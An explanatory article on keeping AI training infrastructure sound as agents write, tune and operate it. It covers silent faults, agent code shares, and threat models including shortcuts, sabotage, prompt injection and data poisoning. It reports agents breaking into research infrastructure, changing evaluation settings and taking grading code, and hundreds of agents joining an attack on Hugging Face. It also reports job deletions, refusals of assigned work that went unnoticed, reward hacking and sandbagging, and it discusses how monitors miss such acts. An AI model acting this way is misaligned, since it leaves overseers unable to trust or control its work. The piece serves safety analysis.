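# Integrity of training infrastructure when AI agents write and tune it

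## How a training run works and what AI agents now do in it

Training infrastructure is the software and machines that turn data and a model design into a trained AI model. It has integrity when the finished model is the one that the developers' data, design and settings should have produced, with no faults or unauthorized changes. People wrote nearly all of this software a few years ago, but AI agents now write much of it. These agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. They also choose settings and look after runs in progress. An agent's mistake, shortcut or deliberate act can therefore carry over into a successor model, which is a later model trained with code, data or settings that an earlier model helped to produce. The hardest faults to find are silent errors, which change the result of training without causing a crash or an error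 message.

### One training step

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The training program repeats a cycle called a training step, often hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, it reads some data, calculates how the weights should change, and adjusts them slightly.

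The work is far too large for a single chip, so a run consists of many parallel processes, usually one per chip. Engineers call each of these processes a rank. Take a run with 1,000 ranks, which is small by current standards. The data code has already cleaned, shuffled and cut up the text. At the start of the step it reads a batch of perhaps a few million tokens and gives each rank a different thousandth of it. Every rank holds a copy of the same weights, written θ. (When the weights do not fit into one chip's memory, engineers divide them over several ranks as well. That adds communication but leaves the logic of the step alone.)

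Rank *i* runs its share of the batch through the model and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted:

$$L_i(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens on that rank, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The rank then works backward through the same computation to find the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Nearly all of this arithmetic happens inside kernels, small programs that each perform one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip.

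Each rank has seen only its own thousandth of the batch, so the 1,000 gradients differ. Communication code combines them with a collective operation, a communication step in which all ranks take part. The usual choice is all-reduce, which sums a value over the ranks and gives each of them the result. Dividing by the number of ranks *N* gives the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

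The optimizer uses this average to update the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it, so θ becomes θ − η*ḡ*, where η is the learning rate. Most large runs use a refinement such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*), and moves the weight by roughly η*m*/√*v*. One wrong gradient therefore affects these averages for many steps. Since all ranks began the step with the same weights and applied the same update, they should finish it with the same weights. This equality is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of a correct run.

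Checkpointing code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything the job needs to resume: weights, optimizer state, random-number state and position in the data. Chips fail often in a run of this size, and when one does, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint. The job configuration sits above all these layers and consists of the files and commands that set the learning rate, batch size, mixture of data sources, numerical precision and version of every other layer the job loads.

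Reinforcement learning follows next-token prediction. The model attempts tasks, a grading program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. The layers stay much the same, except that the grading program now determines what the model learns.

### Why a wrong program can still train

Bugs in training code are seldom as obvious as a bug in a payroll program, where someone who is paid the wrong amount complains. A training run produces billions of model weights that nobody could have predicted, and a run with a real fault often still produces a model that works.

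Some simple mathematics accounts for this. Suppose the optimizer should move the weights against the true gradient *g* but, because of a fault, moves them against some other direction *d*. For a short move,

$$L(\theta - \eta d) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot d$$

The loss falls whenever *g*·*d* is positive, that is, when *d* lies within 90 degrees of *g*. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, so a program can compute a badly wrong gradient and still reduce the loss, though more slowly.

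Training has to tolerate errors in the gradient even when the code is correct, because each batch is a small random sample of the data and its gradient differs from that of the full dataset. These sampling errors point in different directions at each step and largely cancel, so gradient descent still works. A fault in the code can cause an error that points the same way at every step and accumulates. If every step has a random error of size σ and a constant error of size *b*, then after *T* steps the random errors add up to about σ√*T* and the constant ones to *bT*. If *b* is one hundredth of σ, nobody inspecting a single step would notice the constant error, but its total matches that of the random errors after 10,000 steps and is about three times as large after 100,000. This calculation is rough because it treats the steps as independent. In real training, later gradients counteract earlier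 errors that raised the loss, but not errors that the loss doesn't measure.

If one of the 1,000 ranks in the earlier example contributes zeros to every all-reduce, the average gradient shrinks by about a thousandth and its direction barely changes, so the loss curve looks normal. If the data code assigns documents to ranks at random, the run loses only a thousandth of its training data. But if that rank always reads the same source, such as one containing all of the Icelandic text, the finished model will have learned almost no Icelandic, and an average loss over everything else won't reveal this. A log of each rank's gradient size would show the zeros at the first step.

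Engineers also cannot test a training run as they ordinarily test a program, by comparing its output with a known right answer, because nobody knows the correct final weights of a model that has never been trained before. Training it twice would double the cost, and a difference in the final weights would not by itself show a fault, because a faultless run with the data in another order ends at different weights and about the same loss. Even the same data in the same order can give different results. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ in the last digit from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a parallel job does not always add in the same order. A program has bitwise determinism when the same inputs and code give exactly the same bits each time, and engineers have to build this in deliberately.

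Developers forecast the large model's loss by training a series of small models and fitting a curve of loss against computing power. A fault that raises the loss by less than the forecast's margin of error looks like a design that is slightly worse than expected.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed two faults of this kind in August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A training-data bug led the model Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that the data should only have taught it to flag. Anthropic caught this during training and fixed it. The other fault occurred in reinforcement learning for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where the models' written reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in an estimated 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic calls that estimate a lower bound and aims to bring the rate below 0.1%. A model whose reasoning affects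 its score can learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Training continued despite both faults, and Benzinga does not report whether a person or an agent wrote the code responsible.

### How much of the work agents do

Several developers have published figures, but these measure different things. In February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's production codebase. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Benzinga reported that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the share at a "large majority". Merging a change means adding it to the shared code, normally through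 a pull request, which is a proposed change that its author submits for review.

AI generated 25% of new code across Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. By that count, agents made about one change in eight on their own, though humans may still have reviewed those changes.

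"Production code" includes websites and billing systems as well as training code, so these percentages don't establish the figure for training infrastructure. The share of lines is also a poor measure of who made the decisions, because a person who specifies a change closely and has an agent write the code has still designed the change.

OpenAI's evidence is more directly relevant because it covers only the company's research organization. *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, sorts the output of OpenAI's coding agents by type of work, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August, that category, technical help and the monitoring of runs had all grown, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers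 worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computation a day at OpenAI's public prices.

Running time is an input, though, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that nobody has shown equally large gains in scientific output. OpenAI's own figures on success also suggest that agents needed a good deal of human correction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI measured the work again for a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) on November 18. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported from that post that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs,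 and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. If those numbers hold at other companies, agents are currently more reliable at checking training runs than at writing the hardest parts of the system.

Whether all this makes AI research faster is disputed, and the answers depend on the measure used. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its research was significantly faster with AI but probably less than twice as fast as it would be without it. The company was less confident in this view than before because its tests had stopped showing improvement. METR, an independent evaluator, then spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration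 to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks chosen, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

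Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. But on November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors, rather than research that runs without people. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence from a new evaluation that AI cannot yet do AI research without people.

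For integrity, how much of the system agents work on matters more than how much time they save. Agents that write most of the code could introduce a fault even if they save no time. Speed matters mainly because people have less time to review each change when changes arrive faster.

### An early case: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. It proposes variants of a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best variants become the starting material for the next round. On May 14, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had improved a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. A chip multiplies large matrices in blocks, and how the program divides them affects how long the arithmetic units wait for data. AlphaEvolve found a division that made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's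 training time by 1%.

Those two numbers imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so this small program handled a sizeable part of the arithmetic behind the weights. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had cut such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and had sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for relating the tokens of a text to one another, by up to 32.5%.

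Kernels suit this method because an evaluator can score them. A faster multiplication should give the same product as before, apart from rounding, so the evaluator can time each variant and compare its output with that of a reference implementation, which is a simpler, independently written version of the computation. The score is reliable only for the cases the evaluator tests, so a high score doesn't show that a kernel works for a matrix shape that was left out.

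A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core component of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly used it to design the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and one circuit it proposed went into the silicon. In two days it found more efficient cache replacement policies (rules for what to keep in fast memory), which had previously taken people months. Other organizations use it too. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality, and Google Cloud lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a customer that uses it to generate GPU kernels. General-purpose models now do similar work. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made model-training code run 52 times faster in an isolated optimization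 exercise.

### Writing code, tuning settings and operating jobs

One agent may edit a kernel, another may pick a learning rate and a third may restart a crashed job. All three take part in training the model, but they have different access permissions. Figures on the share of code written by agents measure only the editing.

Code changes affect the most runs and are the easiest to trace. An agent that writes code needs access to a repository, and it submits its work as a pull request that shows each altered line. The change has no effect until somebody merges it and a job loads the new version. After that, it affects every run that uses the file, perhaps for years, including runs that nobody had planned when the agent wrote it.

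To tune the job configuration, an agent runs many small experiments, compares the results and proposes values for the large run. According to Anthropic's account in HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude executes a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed and falls short mainly in judging which goals are worth pursuing. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown. Unlike a bug, a bad setting doesn't make any line of code wrong. The program accepts a data mixture with 2% of some source or with 4%, and either number looks plausible to a reviewer. To judge the setting, the reviewer needs to see the experiments behind it.

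Operating a live job requires the most immediate access, with credentials for the machines, the storage and the scheduler that starts and stops jobs. An operator watches the loss, replaces failed chips, decides which checkpoint to resume from and sometimes skips a stretch of data after a sudden jump in the loss. These actions immediately affect a model already in training, and the evidence of them is in logs and command histories, which a reviewer of pull requests would not see. Agents have moved into this work quickly. OpenAI reports that they excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them.

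Agents can also reach live systems that nobody assigned them to operate. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

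People also check on agents less often when they hand over long tasks. In one case Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, Claude agents refused parts of the work the company had assigned them, and according to Benzinga no human operator noticed until a manual review three days later.

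## Threat models: mistakes, shortcuts, sabotage and outside attackers

Suppose a data-preparation program begins to drop most of the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The agent that last edited the program may have misread a file format or tightened a filter to finish a slow job on time. Or it may be a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developer would reject, that dropped the examples on purpose. It may also have followed instructions that an outsider planted in a web page. The successor model turns out the same in all four cases, and counting the examples that reached training would reveal the loss. The cause still matters because an engineer who fixes a mistake is usually done with it, while a saboteur or an attacker may try again somewhere else.

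### Four causes

Of these threats, honest mistakes require the least of an agent. It needs only ordinary permission to edit a file, and it doesn't have to act again, because merged code stays in use. Most errors waste computing power or leave the successor model a little weaker, but some affect safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a technical error that let reward code see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to graphical-interface tasks, office work and a few scientific and technical environments, but it had also affected two previous models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported the same kind of leak for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

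Anthropic does not know how much the leak changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason out of sight. In one test, models have to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When they reasoned at length, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. Nobody has shown that the leak caused the increase, and a more capable model might have improved anyway. Errors in training code typically leave this kind of uncertainty, because a developer can fix the code quickly without learning how the error affected the weights.

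An agent that takes a shortcut accepts damage elsewhere to finish its task or raise its score. Shortcuts aimed at a score are called reward hacking. Shortcuts take more skill than errors because the agent has to find a way around an obstacle, and it may use permissions that nobody meant it to use. It normally stops trying when the task ends. In the summer of 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these incidents reflected poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

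Mistakes can occur anywhere in the code, but shortcuts tend to weaken the checks, because a test or a permission is often what keeps an agent from finishing its task. An agent that loosens a numerical tolerance until a failing test passes leaves behind a faulty kernel and a test that will pass the next faulty kernel. Reinforcement learning can also pass the habit of taking shortcuts on to a successor model. Anthropic screens its training environments for tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. The screening found many and missed some, and the company thinks that mistakes in building environments may have contributed to Mythos Preview's habit of forcing its way past obstacles. If agents with that habit build the next environments, they could repeat those mistakes and pass the habit on without anyone intending it.

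Sabotage demands more of a model than mistakes or shortcuts do. The model needs an aim that persists across sessions, although an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the others. It also needs access to something important and enough skill to make a harmful change look ordinary. A cruder saboteur could do slightly poor work on everything, which takes little skill but a lot of repetition. As a result of sabotage, the successor model might be weaker or have had worse safety training. The most serious result would be a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the developer's tests do not reproduce.

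Anthropic deliberately built a model of this kind to test its own methods. Its alignment audit, which had caught the misaligned models in every earlier exercise, missed this one. But the company's monitoring detected the model's harmful behaviour, and its tools for screening reinforcement learning data flagged the data that had produced it. Although this was only one model, and the people who built it knew what to look for afterwards, the result suggests that developers should check what goes into training as well as test the finished model.

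An outside attacker needs no account at the company. Agents read web pages, bug reports and software documentation, where an attacker can plant instructions that an agent carries out with its own permissions. This is called prompt injection. An attacker can also tamper with a software package that the training code loads, or publish text in the hope that it ends up in the training data. The possible effects are the same as for sabotage, but a person supplies the skill and patience, so evidence that a model is bad at long-term scheming gives little reassurance about this threat.

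Anthropic concedes that its monitoring depends to a significant extent on models not knowing how it works. The monitoring would therefore be somewhat less effective against behaviour that a competent outsider, or an earlier Claude model, had planted by poisoning training data. Anthropic considers such an attempt very unlikely. Its security programme is designed to stop most non-state attackers but excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. An agent that operates training jobs would have the same access, as would anyone who steered it.

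### What two incidents show about intent

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from an Anthropic computing cluster. Anthropic describes both deletions as inadvertent but clearly against what the user wanted, so they fall somewhere between a mistake and a reckless shortcut. They don't resemble sabotage, because deleted jobs are conspicuous, the model gained nothing by deleting them, and the owners could restart the jobs from their latest checkpoints if they had saved any.

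The first stage of the automated monitoring flagged both incidents, but the system did not pass them on to the researchers who review the most worrying cases. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrates on the paths to catastrophe that most concern the company. A monitor tuned to find sabotage can therefore miss an accident, even a large one, and most of the evidence so far concerns accidents.

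OpenAI says that on July 19, 2026, five of its agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on the company's own research computers, and that they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this account in November in "AI #195". The shutdown of OpenAI's container service came on July 20. Unlike the deletions, the July 19 episode was tampering, because the agents made unauthorized changes on purpose. But grading code is mainly useful to an agent trying to get a better grade, so a shortcut explains the episode better than a plan to damage a later model.

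The behavior of OpenAI's agents elsewhere that month supports this reading. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz reviews METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents working on separate tasks had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly wanted the results, though many acted purely to help other agents.

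Changes made for this reason can still do harm. Researchers use evaluations to decide which version of a model to keep, and an agent that alters a reinforcement learning grader to raise its own score can change what a successor learns, even if it has no interest in the successor.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

A developer can easily reject a bad pull request and can undo a merged one in minutes, but the weights keep the effect of every training step that ran with the faulty code. To remove that effect, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the training from there. If a fault enters a run of 100,000 steps at step 30,000 and someone finds it at step 90,000, the developer has to repeat 60,000 steps, or all 90,000 if nobody kept a checkpoint from step 30,000 or earlier. Fast detection therefore matters even when the harm is fully reversible.

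Some harm remains after a faulty model is withdrawn. According to Anthropic, training a new model on an older model's outputs often transfers the older model's tendencies, so a faulty model can still influence models that learned from it. A developer can trace those models only with a record of which data went into each one. A false research result may already have shaped decisions about what to train next, and no company can recall weights that someone has copied to an outside server.

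Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the irreversible threats come down to a model copying its own weights out of the company and a model keeping an unauthorized copy of itself running inside the company. Tampering with training code would mostly fall in the reversible group, where the safety argument is that the company would notice in time and repair the damage.

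In April, Anthropic supported that argument partly with a small calculation. Suppose that a model makes a harmful attempt with probability *p* at each of *n* good opportunities, independently. The probability of exactly one attempt is

$$P(1) = n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The probability of exactly one attempt is largest when *p* = 1/*n*, but even then it is only 44% for three opportunities and about 37% for a large number. So a model is more likely than not to make either no attempts or at least two, and someone is more likely to notice repeated attempts than a single one.

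But much of that majority is the case in which the model makes no attempts. With many opportunities and *p* = 1/*n*, the probabilities are about 37% for no attempt, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. If the model makes one attempt, the chance that it makes another is 26 out of 63, or about 42%, and lower still if it makes attempts more rarely. The calculation does not establish Anthropic's stronger claim, that a model which tried once would probably try several times. Anthropic has other grounds for that claim, including evidence that Mythos Preview is poor at controlling how often it acts. In shared training code, though, a single change can affect every later run, so it would be unwise to count on a second chance to catch its author.

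Detection may also not always be quick. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### Anthropic's pathways and ratings

In April, Anthropic defined its subject narrowly, leaving out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It did count harmful side effects of a misaligned action, which includes the more reckless shortcuts. It also considered only very large effects, such as a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, so an agent that ruined a month of training would not qualify.

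The company asked whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It could not rely on the model's lack of access. Mythos Preview worked throughout the company's research and model training, and although it could not manage access permissions, it had the opportunity to do most of the things that worried Anthropic. The assessment covers six pathways, four of which concern research, code and data. Anthropic rated each factor that reduces the risk:

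| Pathway | Reasons the model would not try | Reasons an attempt would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Likely lack of propensity: moderate. Training that rewards good work on similar tasks: weak | Limited trust in the model's work: moderate. Monitoring: weak |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Limited trust in the model's work: weak |
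| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Other security infrastructure: moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Data review and monitoring: weak. Future, improved safeguards: weak |

Diffuse sandbagging means deliberately doing poor work on many tasks. The model might write buggy or slow code, report false data, or give a wrong answer to a small question, such as what is causing a bug. Each act is simple and looks like an innocent mistake. Monitoring was rated weak because a model may not need to write down any reasoning to work badly. Anthropic relied instead on the idea that researchers would notice sandbagging if there were enough of it to matter. For a project that is some employee's main priority, it thought sandbagging was unlikely to reverse the conclusions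 or to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment or safeguard correctly. But a safety measure that takes four months instead of one may not be ready in time for the model it was meant for.

In targeted undermining, the model would instead choose a few important places and plant a damaging bug or alter an experiment to reverse its result. People would recognize this as misconduct if they saw it. Anthropic believes that it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the act reasonably soon, and that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, since people would search for others after finding one. It expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, where there is no altered code to find.

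The backdoors in the third pathway are security holes in the company's software that later models could find more easily than people could. (Researchers also use "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour in a model, which belongs under data poisoning.) If Mythos Preview created such a hole, Anthropic thinks it would most likely be a shortcut that the model opened to get past a technical obstacle and then left open. Code that affects security gets more consistent review than early research code, and ordinary network controls would limit what an intruder could do. This is the only one of the four pathways with no weak rating.

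Data poisoning has the weakest safeguards. Agents write and edit training data, so a model could try to slip in examples that teach its successor something harmful. Giving the successor consistent new goals would be difficult, because the model would have to add enough data to change the successor but not so much that it looked suspicious. Teaching a bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations would take less data. Either attack would take more than one session, so an isolated lapse would not be enough. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much but not all of its training data, and people check samples by hand. It expects this to catch most flagrantly harmful material and any large volume of suspicious data, but says it is not enough to rule out the risk. The other weak safeguard depends on a forecast that audits will have improved by the time the successor is ready.

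The only moderate factor against poisoning is therefore the model's apparent lack of any wish to do it. The factors in the table are also not fully independent, although they are rated separately. Anthropic infers that the model has no such wish partly from the absence of warning signs, and it expects monitoring to work partly because the model is bad at hiding things. If Mythos Preview were better at concealment than the tests indicated, both judgments would be weaker. Overall, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

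### The move to "low", and METR's reviews

Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new assessment covered Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, Model 2, and added two pathways, in which a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them.

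In April, Anthropic argued that a harmful plan would have difficulty spreading among many copies of a model, because the copies communicate through text that people or monitors read. If such a plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and they had mostly stopped by the time anyone shut them out. Hundreds of separate agents had organized themselves in a way that Anthropic's argument made sound unlikely. This does not refute Anthropic's claim about its own systems, because OpenAI's monitoring was different.

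thezvi accepts that catastrophe is unlikely in the near term but leans towards rating the risk "medium". His main complaint concerns scope. By excluding sloppy code and honest mistakes, Anthropic left out the sort of harm that had just occurred at OpenAI, where most of the damage was incidental and included corruption of the training pipeline. He is right that this is a gap for anyone concerned with training infrastructure. A developer could accept every one of Anthropic's ratings and still have no estimate of how often agents break its training code by accident. He also doubts the claim that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk. Anthropic's reasoning was partly that few people would want to cause a catastrophe, and he replies that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

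METR has reviewed several of these assessments and has broadly agreed with the overall ratings while disputing parts of the reasoning. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect bad behaviour, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis or experiments, and recommended closer study of how models behave when they recognize a test and of misaligned reasoning that they disguise.

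METR made this criticism about an earlier model, but it also applies directly to the ratings in the table. "Likely lack of propensity", the only moderate factor against data poisoning, rests largely on the alignment assessment. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of customers, so there was much less evidence of that kind in April.

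Later reviews differed in how much METR could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A review based only on the report can find weak reasoning but not an incident that Anthropic itself overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR had extensive private data for its review of the section on automated research, in which it raised doubts about the early-warning threshold.

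### Whether tampering could give a model chosen goals

An obvious objection to much of this is that sabotaging training infrastructure would be expensive and annoying, but could hardly produce a successor with the saboteur's goals. The infrastructure moves numbers around, and breaking it makes a model worse. Giving a model a particular goal would mean finding suitable values for billions of weights, which nobody can write by hand.

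For communication code the objection is mostly right. Suppose that a fault adds an error *e* to the average gradient. To teach the model some chosen behaviour, *e* would have to point in the direction in weight space that produces the behaviour. If *e* points in a random direction among *D* weights, the part of it that lies along any one chosen direction has a typical size of

$$\frac{|e|}{\sqrt{D}}$$

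In a model with 100 billion weights, the part of a random error that lies along any given direction is typically about three millionths of the error's size. Errors from lost or badly rounded values are not truly random, but they have no particular reason to line up with a goal. Communication code could push the model in a chosen direction only if some other program had already computed that direction from chosen examples. Comparing the total with the gradients that the ranks computed would then show a contribution that came from none of them.

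Data code is different because the training run itself does the difficult part. The average gradient is a weighted sum over the sources of data:

$$\bar g = \sum_s w_s\, g_s$$

Here *w* is a source's share of the batch and *g* is the average gradient on its examples. The data code sets each source's contents and share. Someone who adds examples of a behaviour does not need to know which weights produce it, because the training program calculates the gradient. They only need to write the examples in ordinary language. The evidence is also in ordinary language, and anyone can find it by comparing the text that reached the model with the text that was supposed to.

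Reward code can also steer a model, within limits. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the gradient is

$$g = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where *y* is the model's attempt at task *x*, *r* is the reward and *b* is a baseline such as the average reward. Because the average covers only attempts that the model makes, a changed grader can strengthen any behaviour that the model already shows now and then, but it cannot reward something the model never tries. A second grader, written independently and run on a sample of attempts, would give different scores.

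Checkpoint code has the most direct access to the model because it writes and reads the weights. In principle it could load any model, but useful weights have to come from training, so a saboteur would first need to train the replacement somewhere else. A more ordinary fault is resuming from the wrong file. If that file predates safety training, the result is a capable model without that training, and this can happen by accident. A stored fingerprint of the correct checkpoint would reveal that the wrong file had been loaded.

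Anthropic's experience supports part of the objection. Its researchers succeeded when they deliberately trained misaligned models, but small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The company gives this evidence limited weight for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in that research.

But a successor can be dangerous even if nobody chose its goals. Training that rewards one kind of bad behaviour can lead a model into other, worse kinds, which Anthropic calls emergent misalignment, and a badly written grader can cause this by accident. A fault can also damage safety training while barely affecting general ability, because safety training is short compared with the rest of training and uses a small part of the data. Even communication code could cause such a fault. If the rank that contributes zeros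 is the one that reads the refusal examples, rather than the Icelandic text, the successor keeps its skills but never learns to refuse. This would show up in the same log of gradient sizes.

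## Code that selects and prepares training data

Agents now help build the long chain of programs that processes documents before a model trains on them. In *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI describe training 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. Agents wrote web crawlers, tuned classifiers and generated training examples for six data pipelines. The pipelines had more than 30 processing stages and produced 1,053 subsets of data, which is more than anyone can read. Most errors in such code leave a trace, but usually in a count or log that someone has to compare with an expected value.

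### Collecting, filtering and generating text

A buggy crawler usually collects too little. If it can't follow the "next page" links on a medical site, the model learns only the start of each article, and nothing in later stages shows that the rest is missing. The 801 team checked for this by dividing the number of pages retrieved by an estimate of the site's size, and agents revised the crawler when pages seemed to be missing. The estimates came from search-engine-optimization tools and are rough, so the ratio would reveal a crawler that misses half a site but probably not one that misses 5% of it.

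Crawlers also pick up text that outsiders wrote to get it into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can feasibly do this through public discussion interfaces on web pages. It also offers a way to estimate how much of this text survives crawling and curation.

Filters then discard unwanted pages, but a wrong threshold lets some through. The 801 team's trial models produced advertisements. One model, given only the word "deepseek", printed what looked like an API key (a password for a software service) and then repeated a block of configuration text until it reached its length limit. Agents traced this to poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data. Sequences with almost no variety, such as one token repeated from start to finish, can also make the loss spike. This happened twice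 early in the training of Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers then dropped any sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens, which is 1% of the sequence length.

Many filters are small classifiers, and agents need a set of correct answers to improve them. In the 801 project, a stronger model wrote the answers. Comparing against them showed that three classifiers became less accurate in their second version before improving in the third. But the score measures agreement with the stronger model, so it can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Checking against a few hundred labels written by people could reveal those mistakes.

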